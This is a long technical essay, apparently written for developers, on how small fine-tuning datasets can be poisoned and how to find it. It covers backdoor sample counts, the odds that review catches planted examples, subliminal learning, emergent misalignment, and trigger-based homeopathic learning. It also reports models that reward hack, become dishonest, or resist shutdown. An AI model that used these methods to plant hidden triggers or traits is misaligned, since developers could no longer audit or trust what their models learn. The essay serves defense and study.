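Models also generalize some behaviors more easily than others from a few examples. In one setting, Sun and colleagues got models to insert a year in 77.9% of poems but a celebrity's name in only 12.7%. After training on seven different years, the models used about 39, most of them new, but they mostly repeated the few names they had been trained on. Longer outputs were also harder to poison. In a weaker version of the attack, the success rate fell from 33.7% for 100-word outputs to 11.4% for 1,000-word outputs.

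The harmful command in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment was probably hard to teach because the agent had to produce it exactly, alongside the correct command, and only under the right condition. This is a guess, since they tested only one such command.

Training settings also affect how well planted examples work. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues needed 20 planted examples at a high learning rate and 90 at a low one. Sun and colleagues found that an attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, and 43.1% of the time with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They attribute the gap to the training method itself, but they also used a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA, which may explain part of it.

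The developer in the invented case therefore can't assume that an attacker needs at least 250 planted examples, or even 50. For simple behaviors, ten is a safer assumption.

### The odds for a sample audit

Suppose that a dataset has N examples, that k of them are planted, and that an auditor reads n at random. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Of those samples, C(N − k, n) contain no planted example at all. So

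P(at least one seen) = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

When the sample is a small part of the dataset, the chance that a random sample contains at least one planted example is very close to 1 − e^(−nk/N), where nk/N is the average number of planted examples in a sample.

If 250 of a million examples are planted, an auditor who reads 1,000 has a 22% chance of finding at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would need to read about 12,000. At the reading and judging speeds assumed earlier, this would take one person around 1,070 hours, more than ten times as long as reviewing the whole invented dataset.

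Sampling works much better in a small dataset. If ten examples in the hypothetical dataset of 1,000 are planted, a sample of 200 includes at least one 89% of the time. If 50 are planted, the sample is almost certain to include some. But it would include only ten of the 50 on average, and the developer would train on the other 40 unless someone looked further after finding the first few.

### The odds that reviewers catch everything

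In a full review, the outcome depends on the detection rate d, the chance that a reader rejects a planted example on reaching it. If d is the same for every planted example, and catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching another, then

average number missed = k(1 − d)

P(all caught) = d^k

P(at least one caught) = 1 − (1 − d)^k

A reader who has a 90% chance of catching each planted example will miss five out of 50 on average, and will catch all 50 only 0.5% of the time. Two such readers working independently would together catch 99% on average, and all 50 about 60% of the time.

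| Planted | Detection rate | Missed on average | All caught | At least one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 9 | Under 0.1% | 65% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 35% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 45 | Under 0.1% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 60% | Over 99.9% |
| 250 | 0.9 | 25 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 250 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 8% | Over 99.9% |

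A detection rate of 0.9 may be optimistic. In *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), inspectors from professional data-labeling companies caught 91.67% of the poisoned images in which the attacker had changed only the label. But the test used a single collection of images, and a wrong label on a photograph is easier to notice than slightly wrong advice.

The little evidence on text is less encouraging. *Thought-Transfer* used a strong language model to check reasoning examples for inconsistencies. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 14% of clean examples, the model caught only 18% of the better-disguised planted ones, hardly better than flagging at random. People may do better, but a developer shouldn't assume so without testing them. Detection rates may also be lower when there are fewer planted examples, since readers tend to miss rare faults.

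The calculation for two readers is also optimistic, because people tend to miss the same examples. If one planted example in 20 looked fine to everyone, the chance of catching all 50 would be at most 8%, however many people read them.

The same formulas show how much a review that finds nothing can rule out. At a detection rate of 0.9, a reader would miss both of two planted examples only 1% of the time, so a clean result makes it unlikely that there was more than one. At 0.1, a reader would miss all of 28 planted examples about 5% of the time, so a dataset could pass review and still contain more than enough of them to plant a simple behavior.

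### What to do after finding one

A reader is far more likely to catch at least one planted example than to catch them all. A reader with a 6% chance of recognizing each planted example will catch at least one of 50 about 95% of the time. The developer can then remove the others, but only by acting on the source of that example as well as the example itself.

If a reader finds one planted example and the attack needs dozens, the attacker probably planted others. These probably came from the same source, and readers may already have approved them. Rereading them would help only a little, since readers have already missed them once. The developer should remove everything from that source, including examples that looked fine. This is possible only if the provenance record shows who supplied each example.

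Nearly all of the 60 to 90 faulty examples expected in the invented dataset would be honest mistakes. To check for sabotage, the developer can look for several faults that push the model in the same direction or share an unusual feature, and can set a source's examples aside while someone investigates. If a contractor supplied 100 of the 1,000 examples, replacing them all would take two reviewers about 18 hours of combined reading and judging, plus the time to write the replacements. This is worth doing if the suspicion is reasonable.

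An attacker might have worked through several contributors, so once reviewers find one planted example, they should search the whole dataset for others like it.

If the developer has already trained the model, starting again from the pretrained version is safest. In one *Thought-Transfer* test, a planted behavior appeared 81% of the time before further training on an equally large clean dataset and 80% afterward. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated one of their backdoors with clean fine-tuning, but this took about 100,000 examples.

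Review can also defeat an attack without catching every planted example, if too few remain for the attack to work. If a behavior takes 50 examples and the attacker plants 100, a reader with a detection rate of 0.9 would leave about ten. In general, an attacker who needs T examples to survive review has to plant about T ÷ (1 − d), where d is the detection rate. For T = 50 and d = 0.9, that is 500 examples, or half the hypothetical dataset, which the reviewers would almost certainly notice.

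This protection is much weaker against an attack that needs few examples and disguises them well. If ten examples are enough for the attack to work and readers catch only one in ten, the attacker can plant 11 and expect about ten to survive. There is also nearly a one-in-three chance that readers would catch none of them, in which case nothing would prompt anyone to investigate the source.

### Repeated passes

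Ten training passes over a dataset with ten planted examples would expose the model to planted text 100 times. If seeing one planted example ten times had as much effect as seeing ten different ones, repetition would undo much of a small dataset's advantage.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) gives the most direct evidence that an attack succeeds more often after more passes over the training data. With the same planted examples, the attack succeeded 21.4% of the time after two passes and 92.8% after ten. The model learned the planted examples more slowly than the ordinary ones, presumably because they differed from the rest of the data. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) also reports that success rose gradually during training. In *Thought-Transfer*, success rose sharply and leveled off after three or four passes.

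Other results are weaker or point the other way. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested extra passes of preference training on a model that had largely resisted an attack. Increasing the number of passes from one to as many as five usually made the attack somewhat more effective, but the effect didn't rise steadily, and the planted words still became less than ten percentage points more common. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that training a model repeatedly on 5,000 planted examples alone produced no backdoor, but adding clean data to the same examples did.

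None of these experiments varied both the number of planted examples and the number of passes, so they don't show how much repetition reduces the number an attacker needs. But if ten passes make a fixed number of planted examples more effective, an attacker can probably reach the same success rate with fewer of them. The developer in the invented case should assume that repetition helps the attacker.

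Stopping training early is a partial defense that works even if nobody suspects an attack, but it can make the model less accurate. In the 2023 experiment, accuracy on legitimate tasks was 4.5% lower after two passes than after ten. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth and keeping all ten passes reduced the attack's success to 29.9%, but lowered accuracy by 8.0%. A developer who saves a version of the model after each pass can choose the earliest one that behaves well enough.

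### Who could plant examples

The most obvious suspects are the people paid to write the data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors and that an attacker could infiltrate them, though there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison web pages. Sun and colleagues also point to vendors and public repositories, whose datasets developers download without checking.

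Attackers can also plant examples through web pages. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60. That is around 40,000 images. A small dataset drawn from websites faces the same risk on a smaller scale. Anyone with an account could have written some of the answers LIMA took from websites, and LIMA's automatic filters were not designed to catch sabotage.

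If the developer's own staff write all 1,000 examples, outsiders lose most of these routes, but an employee could still write poisoned examples, approve a colleague's, or change the file after the review. Requiring two people other than the author to review each example makes the first two harder. To detect later changes, the developer can record the approved file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the contents do, and compare it with the hash of the file used for training.

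### Poison from pretraining

These precautions cover only the small dataset. The pretrained model that the developer starts from may already contain a backdoor.

*Gaperon* (2025) planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data of its own family of English and French models. The triggers, which made the models switch languages, still worked reliably at the end of training, although the planted text was spread among trillions of tokens and the models had trained on it only once.

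Fine-tuning on good examples may weaken such a backdoor even if nobody knows it exists. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor during pretraining that made the model switch to German, then brought its success rate close to zero by fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers. But those examples directly opposed the planted behavior, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted may have no examples that oppose it. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work in which backdoors in larger models survived safety training, and they regard the question as unresolved.

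## What a dataset can teach that no reader can see in it

A detection rate makes sense only if a bad example contains something that a careful enough reader could recognize. But some training data change a model's behavior even though no single example looks wrong. The change may come from hidden traces of the model that wrote the text, or it may appear only when certain examples are combined.

### Preferences carried by number lists

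Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (instructions that precede a conversation) telling it to love owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply containing anything but numbers in the requested format, and fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the system prompt, yet it came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also appeared with program code and written-out reasoning. It isn't limited to small models, since the original experiments included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

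Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A typical prompt gave five numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362, and asked for up to ten more. A typical reply began 654, 823, 571. They describe such data as showing little or no trace of the trait to a human reader or a language model judge.

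Student models were trained on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats, and each was then asked for its favorite animal 20 times in each of 50 wordings. One student named cats 87% of the time and another only 3%, though both had trained on the same lists. The first learned through a very small LoRA adapter, while the second adjusted all its weights. The adapter had a rank of one, meaning that training could change each block of weights in only one independent direction.

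Researchers have disagreed about LoRA's role. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, but they had used the same learning rate at every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the preference passed most strongly at the lowest ranks, and with 500,000 lists it passed even without LoRA. The result therefore depends on the training method as well as the lists, so someone who reviews a dataset without knowing how the developer will train on it can't say what it will teach.

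Nief and colleagues also found that an acquired trait can depend on the system prompt used in training. They trained a student model on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. Under that same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals. The rate was 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's standard prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. A developer who tests a model under different instructions from those used in training could easily miss such a trait.

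A developer could also test for the wrong trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared how much students' preferences changed across families of 30 related traits. In 678 of 900 cases, the student's preference for some other trait increased more than its preference for the teacher's trait. For instance, a teacher that favored emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

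### Why the trait passes between copies

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this theorem.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding et al., 2026) shows how this works when the teacher differs from the base model by a single vector, Δ, added to its internal activity. The student's first training step then points approximately along FΔ, where F is a matrix that measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to each direction of change. F can stretch or shrink parts of Δ but can't reverse them, so Δ·FΔ ≥ 0 and the step never leads away from the teacher overall.

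For example, suppose Δ is one unit long in each of two directions, and predictions about number lists are 100 times as sensitive to the first direction as to the second. The first training step then moves the student 100 times as far in the first direction. With more training, the student moves the full unit in the first direction and slowly catches up in the second.

Random variation in the teacher's text interferes with this catching up. A written list records which numbers the teacher picked, but not how probable the alternatives were. When Chen and colleagues gave students the teacher's full probabilities, the students recovered Δ almost exactly from a few hundred lists. With text alone, students fell well short even after tens of thousands.

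This is reassuring for small reviewed datasets, which normally contain only text. Feng and colleagues found that when students were trained on 10,000 lists, only those with low-rank adapters clearly acquired the preference. For the other students, training on 25,800 different lists for two passes helped more than training on the 10,000 lists for 40 passes.

But counting examples rather than tokens may make the invented dataset look safer than it is. According to Chen and colleagues, the random variation averages out as the number of tokens grows. A list of ten three-digit numbers takes roughly 40 tokens, so 10,000 lists contain about 400,000, compared with 750,000 in the invented dataset. The tokens within one long answer depend on each other, which probably weakens the signal, but none of these experiments used 1,000 long answers, so the developer shouldn't rely on the dataset's size for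 protection.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how numbers can pass a preference for an animal from a teacher model to a student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes one in which a model associates unrelated tokens. Making "owl" more probable also makes "087" more probable, and a prompt containing "087" can make the model favor owls. But subliminal learning still occurred when other researchers trained students only on tokens without such links. They traced most of the effect to the rare positions in a list where teachers with different traits would write different numbers.

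Blank and colleagues found that the owl or cat instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed pattern that shifts a model's behavior when added to its activity. The student learns a similar vector from the lists. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the effect almost disappeared. Undoing the change along the student's learned vector removed more than half of the effect.

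They also tried to predict which traits could pass to students. They couldn't use a steering vector to induce preferences for four animals, including frogs and rabbits, and those preferences didn't pass to students either. But Feng and colleagues later passed on the frog and rabbit preferences using rank-one adapters and tuned learning rates. A trait that fails to transfer in one experiment may therefore transfer under other training settings.

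### Skills and backdoors

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complicated than a favorite animal, using models with 9 to 35 billion parameters. They trained a teacher model to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer general instructions. They removed anything about letters or spelling, which left 11,000 examples. Training on these examples raised student models' accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to between 44.1% and 59.8%, depending on which weights the researchers trained. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%.

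In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered those questions in French 23.5% of the time, and never did so for male names. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game, and its student attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

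Both of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which a text dataset doesn't contain. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on the French backdoor through text alone, they used 4.5 million lists. The letter-counting result is more relevant to a reviewed dataset, because those students learned from ordinary written answers.

### Narrow data and broad changes of character

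Some datasets change a model's behavior far beyond their subject even without a teacher. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that named bird species, using 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America*, published in 1838, that people no longer use. The model began to act as if it lived in the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. The effect was much weaker in open models. Every name was authentic, so a reviewer checking them against Audubon's book would have found no errors.

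Betley and other colleagues had earlier found a more worrying case, which they called emergent misalignment. A model they trained to write code with security flaws became broadly misaligned in conversations unrelated to programming. A reviewer who knows programming could spot the flaws, but might expect the model to learn only to program badly.

One proposed explanation for both results is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning changes which one it imitates. Someone who uses obsolete bird names probably lived in an earlier era, and someone who writes unsafe code without a warning may be malicious. If this is right, a reviewer should check whether each answer is correct and also ask what kind of person would plausibly write all of them.

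How far a persona spreads beyond the subject of its training data may be partly predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a persona appears on that subject and on others. Once converted to positions on the normal curve, the two rates fell near a straight line across five models and several training methods. The line has to be measured for each pair of subjects, so a reviewer can't use it to decide in advance where to look.

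Datasets made for ordinary training can also have such effects. Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that business-skills training data had made the model more dishonest (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*).

### When clean examples activate a hidden trait

Clarke and colleagues showed that examples that have no effect on their own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean examples. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that dilution strengthens a remedy.

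Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers used a system prompt to instruct the teacher to answer only in German, and asked it to continue number lists in messages that began with the name Michael. They kept 5,000 replies, none of which contained a German word. For the clean data, the original model continued lists in messages with other names or no name.

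A student trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered ordinary questions in German, and neither did one trained only on clean lists. A student trained on the same poisoned lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none. Training on either set alone would not have revealed the problem.

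The mixture's extra training steps don't explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for just as many steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the share of answers in German peaked at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned.

When Clarke and colleagues deleted all the names from the data, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had exceeded 90%. The effect also required the clean data to resemble the poisoned data. When they replaced the clean lists with general instructions from Alpaca, the German answers fell to zero.

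| Trait | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate with the trigger, poisoned only | Rate with the trigger, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Broad misalignment | 194 | 776 | 6.7% (970 examples) | 15.7% |
| Misreading digits as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The persona experiment used Audubon's obsolete bird names as poison and names still in use as clean data, again with Michael as the trigger. No teacher wrote the answers, so subliminal learning can't explain the result. The language model that judged these answers was lenient, which may inflate the persona rates. The digit experiment used a small image classifier, with a white patch in the corner of an image as the trigger.

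The misalignment experiment is the closest to the invented case, because each training set had only 970 examples. In the poisoned examples, the assistant satisfied a stated grading rule without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Each had a system prompt that gave the model only one goal, to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes use such prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, hoping that the model will misbehave only when prompted to. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks, with a system prompt that described it only as a helpful assistant.

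Clarke and colleagues then asked the student questions unrelated to grading. When all 970 examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the student's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When 20% of the examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. Under the ordinary assistant prompt it was 4.5%, so a test with that prompt would have shown almost no effect. Under a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't mention reward hacking, it rose to 9.5%.

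General instruction data also had an effect here, though a weaker one. The rate was 9.7% with Alpaca examples as the clean data and 6.0% with grade-school math problems. Every rate is an average over three runs, each measured at its worst point in training. A reviewer could have seen the reward hacking in each poisoned example, but not that adding 776 good answers would make the student's other behavior worse than adding more reward hacking would.

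### How contrast ties a trait to its trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Each poisoned list carries one unit of the trait, which the student can attribute to the task of continuing a list, to the name Michael, or partly to both. If t is the share it attributes to the task and g the share it attributes to the trigger, training minimizes

n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + c·g²

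where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The constants a and c are penalties for changing how the model responds to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the model represents a whole task much more strongly than a name and a slight adjustment therefore has a large effect. The solution for the trigger's share is

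g = 1 ÷ [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

Suppose a = 1, c = 10 and q = 1. Without clean data, attributing the whole trait to the task incurs a penalty of 1, and attributing it to the trigger incurs a penalty of 10, so the student attributes nearly all of it to the task. Each clean example shows the task without the trait, which adds 1 to the penalty for attributing the trait to the task. After 99 clean examples, that penalty is 100, and attributing the trait to the trigger now incurs the lower penalty.

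| Poisoned | Clean | Share attributed to the task | Share attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 99 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

An ordinary conversation doesn't involve continuing a number list, so only what the student has learned to associate with the trigger can affect its answer. The student trained on ten poisoned examples alone has learned something about German, but almost all of it is tied to number lists. Using 100 poisoned examples hardly helps, because they provide no more contrast than ten.

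With the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), the formula gives the trigger a share of 3% with 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% when 100,000 clean lists are added. These figures are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the match is weak evidence for the formula because they could have chosen other constants. The formula's general shape is more informative, since it correctly implies that unrelated clean data won't help, that a few poisoned examples aren't enough however much clean data surrounds them, and that the effect peaks at an intermediate mixture.

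Measurements inside the students also support the explanation. A student trained only on poisoned lists shifted slightly toward German on every question, though not enough to change its answers. A student trained on the mixture shifted much further when a question mentioned Michael, and hardly at all otherwise.

The regression predicts that poisoned examples alone will never have much effect, but Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

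### Approving the set as well as the examples

Reviewers can approve every example in a dataset and still miss what the dataset as a whole teaches, because what a model learns from one example depends on the others. Reviewers usually divide the work, and if one team approves 194 examples and another approves 776, neither has examined the combination that the model will train on. Training a model on each part separately wouldn't reliably show what it would learn from both together.

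Changes after the review matter for the same reason. If reviewers in the invented case replace 80 faulty examples, the other 920 may then teach something slightly different. A developer may also mix the reviewed examples into a much larger collection, as Suzuki and colleagues did with their safety examples. Any feature found only in the reviewed examples then distinguishes them from the rest.

The same mechanism could affect good conduct. Suppose one contractor wrote all 200 harmful requests and their refusals in the invented dataset, always in formal English. The other 800 examples are casual and contain nothing to refuse. Based on the regression, the model might associate refusing with formal English, and then comply when someone makes a harmful request in slang. Clarke and colleagues didn't test this, but the developer can easily guard against it by having each contractor write examples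 of every kind.

Some bad data can misalign a model without contrasting examples. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice alone, and between 19% and 25% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. They then added a system prompt describing the assistant as malicious to the risky examples, and mixed in 30,000 clean examples without the prompt. The model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers about half the time under the malicious prompt, but only 3% to 5% of the time otherwise, which was no worse than the original model. The clean data had confined the misalignment to conversations with the malicious prompt, so ordinary tests would not find it.

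### Whether human writers would prevent it

If people write every example, there is no teacher model, so there is no subliminal learning in the original sense. This is the best reason to pay human writers when a model could produce acceptable text more cheaply. The benefit depends on the writers not drafting with a chatbot, and a reviewer can't reliably tell from the text whether they did.

Human authorship doesn't prevent the other effects. Audubon's bird names came from a book published long before computers existed, and models trained on them still adopted a 19th-century persona.

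A model can also influence a dataset by choosing examples that people wrote. Feng and colleagues used a system prompt to tell a small model to love owls, then had it score existing pairs of answers from collections including Stack Exchange. They kept the pairs that best fit the prompt and used them for preference training. The resulting models mentioned owls more often, although no model had written any of the Stack Exchange answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a similar selection of 25,000 pairs from 740,000. Training on those pairs made several different models more sycophantic or misaligned.

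Both experiments used thousands of pairs selected to pass on a trait, and neither used supervised fine-tuning. They don't show that a model selecting examples without that aim would also pass on a trait. But developers often let models choose examples, as Wang and colleagues did for STAR-1. So a claim that people wrote a dataset is incomplete unless it also covers who or what selected the examples.

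### Whether a different teacher would prevent it

Traits hidden in number lists are much less likely to reach the student if the teacher is built on a different base model from the student's. In the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues explain this by how each model represents concepts. A steering vector for owls also shifts which numbers the model chooses, and the shift differs between models.

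Using a student from a different model family than the teacher can greatly reduce the transfer of a trait, but doesn't always prevent it. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model on the same million lists, generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

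Preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden preference answers general instructions, and a filter removes every answer that appears to mention the preference. Students from other families can still acquire it from the remaining answers. Feng and colleagues examined one such dataset from a teacher that favored Catholicism. They found words such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment" in about one answer in 200. A stronger filtering model rejected about half of the sampled answers with such words and 2% of the others. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with the stronger model, students named Catholicism about half as often.

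Some signals that seem invisible in prose are therefore only hard to notice. At the same rate, five answers in the invented dataset would contain a telling word. A reader who suspected a religious bias might spot them, but one who didn't would have little reason to object to the word "discernment".

If the company that released the pretrained model also offers a chat version, the developer in the invented case should at least avoid using it as the teacher. The chat version would be the most convenient choice because it already writes in a suitable style and may be free to use, but it shares the student's base. Almost all of these experiments started teacher and student from exactly the same version, so it is unclear how much of the risk remains between a pretrained model and its chat version. Choosing a teacher from another model family avoids this uncertainty, though it doesn't prevent persona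 shifts.

### Whether reading for patterns would help

Reviewers can look for patterns across the whole dataset after they have judged each example. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues tested how well people do this. They had built thousands of datasets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples each. Each dataset changes a model's behavior in a way unrelated to what its examples are about. They showed 64 of them to machine-learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviors each dataset would cause, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed.

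The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right half the time, because many of the datasets caused several of the behaviors. A leading language model was right in 86% of trials. Much of its advantage came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused. When only the behavior each dataset was built to cause counted as correct, the researchers were right 21% of the time and the model 57%, while guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

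These figures probably understate what careful reviewers could do. Participants saw ten examples at first and opened the full set in only 35% of trials. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, enough to read about 600 words at the speed assumed earlier. But unlike reviewers of a real dataset, they knew that every dataset had a hidden effect and had a list of eight to choose from. The student models were also small, with 1.7 billion parameters in the main experiments, although most of the datasets affected larger models too.

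Looking for possible triggers may be more practical than predicting their effects. In the German experiment, a reader couldn't have found German in the number lists, but could have counted how often the name Michael appeared. The developer of the invented dataset could tabulate visible features, such as names, greetings, system prompts, formatting and writers, against the kind of conduct in each response. If 190 of the 200 refusals share a greeting that appears nowhere else, the developer can delete the greeting or add it to ordinary examples.

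Such a table would also show many harmless coincidences, since any thousand examples contain some. Correcting one is easy when the feature is a greeting, and harder when it is a writer's style. For data from several sources, Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing the templates and tags that identify each source before combining the data. They haven't tested this as a defense, and it can't remove a trigger that nobody has thought to look for.

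## Checking a reviewed dataset by training on it and with automated tools

A developer can find out what a small dataset teaches by training on it many times and changing one thing each time, because each run is short. The s1 experiment took seven hours of processor time to train on 1,000 examples. At that speed, one run on the 3.7 million examples in the Apertus mixture would take about 26,000 hours.

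One training run is not enough to check a dataset, because training is partly random. A random seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights, so the same data can produce models that behave differently. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that some examples change the range of models that training can produce without changing the average. If one in 12 models trained on the invented dataset lied often and the other 11 never did, the average might look acceptable, but the developer could still release the one that lied.

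### Leaving out one group at a time

Suppose ten writers each supplied 100 of the invented examples, and the trained model flatters users in 12% of test conversations. To see whether one writer's examples are the cause, the developer can retrain the model several times, leaving out a different writer's examples each time. Retraining without 100 randomly chosen examples shows the effect of having less data.

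| Version of the dataset | Versions | Seeds for each | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Without one writer's 100 examples | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Without 100 random examples | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | | 144 |

At seven hours each, the 144 runs would take about 1,000 hours, or less than a week on eight processors. If flattery varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and each version gets n runs, the margin of error for the difference between two versions is roughly

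margin = 1.96 × s × √(2/n)

With s = 3 percentage points and n = 12, the margin is 2.4 points. A drop from 12% to 5% after leaving out one writer's examples would be clear, but a drop to 11% could be chance. Comparing ten writers also makes it more likely that at least one large difference will appear by chance, so the developer should repeat any striking result with new seeds.

Leaving out single examples is much less practical, because detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take nearly 7,000 runs of each version. Once the developer has used training to narrow the search to one writer, it is easier to have someone reread that writer's 100 examples, which takes about nine hours.

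This method can miss a fault that several writers share. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate, and training on a random 5% was enough to reach it. If the examples from three of the ten writers taught flattery, removing any one writer's examples might likewise make little difference.

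The developer could instead leave out five writers, chosen at random, in each of the 144 runs. Each writer's examples would then be included in about 72 runs and left out of about 72, which cuts the margin to about one point. This design also shows the effect of removing several suspected writers together. But the models would train on 500 examples, and what they learn may differ from what they would learn from the full set.

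A drop in bad behavior after removing examples doesn't prove that those examples were bad. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, removing the clean lists would also have stopped the German answers.

### Why the trial needs the full mixture

Training on a suspicious group of examples alone can exaggerate a fault or hide one. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, fine-tuned a model on a mixture of secure and insecure code, and a language model judge gave its answers an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100. Training on only the most influential examples produced a score about ten times as high. In homeopathic learning, a trait appears only after the developer adds clean data, so training on the suspicious group alone would hide it.

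The trial should therefore use all the data that will go into the final training run, with the same starting model, settings and system prompts. In the invented case, the reviewed set is the whole training mixture. If the developer later adds 20,000 coding examples, the earlier trials no longer show what the released model will learn.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Developers of large datasets can't afford hundreds of runs, so they estimate what retraining would show. This is called data attribution, and its best-known tools are influence functions. They give each training example z a score for its effect on a test answer q:

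score(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with each of the model's weights, and the Hessian H measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. A positive score means removing z should make q less likely.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are (3, 1) for the training example and (2, −1) for the test answer. Without H, the score is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. If the loss curves ten times as sharply in the first direction as in the second, the score becomes 6/10 − 1 = −0.4, and the example seems to discourage the answer. The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model has 49 quintillion entries, so practical methods simplify it or leave it out. The formula also assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks.

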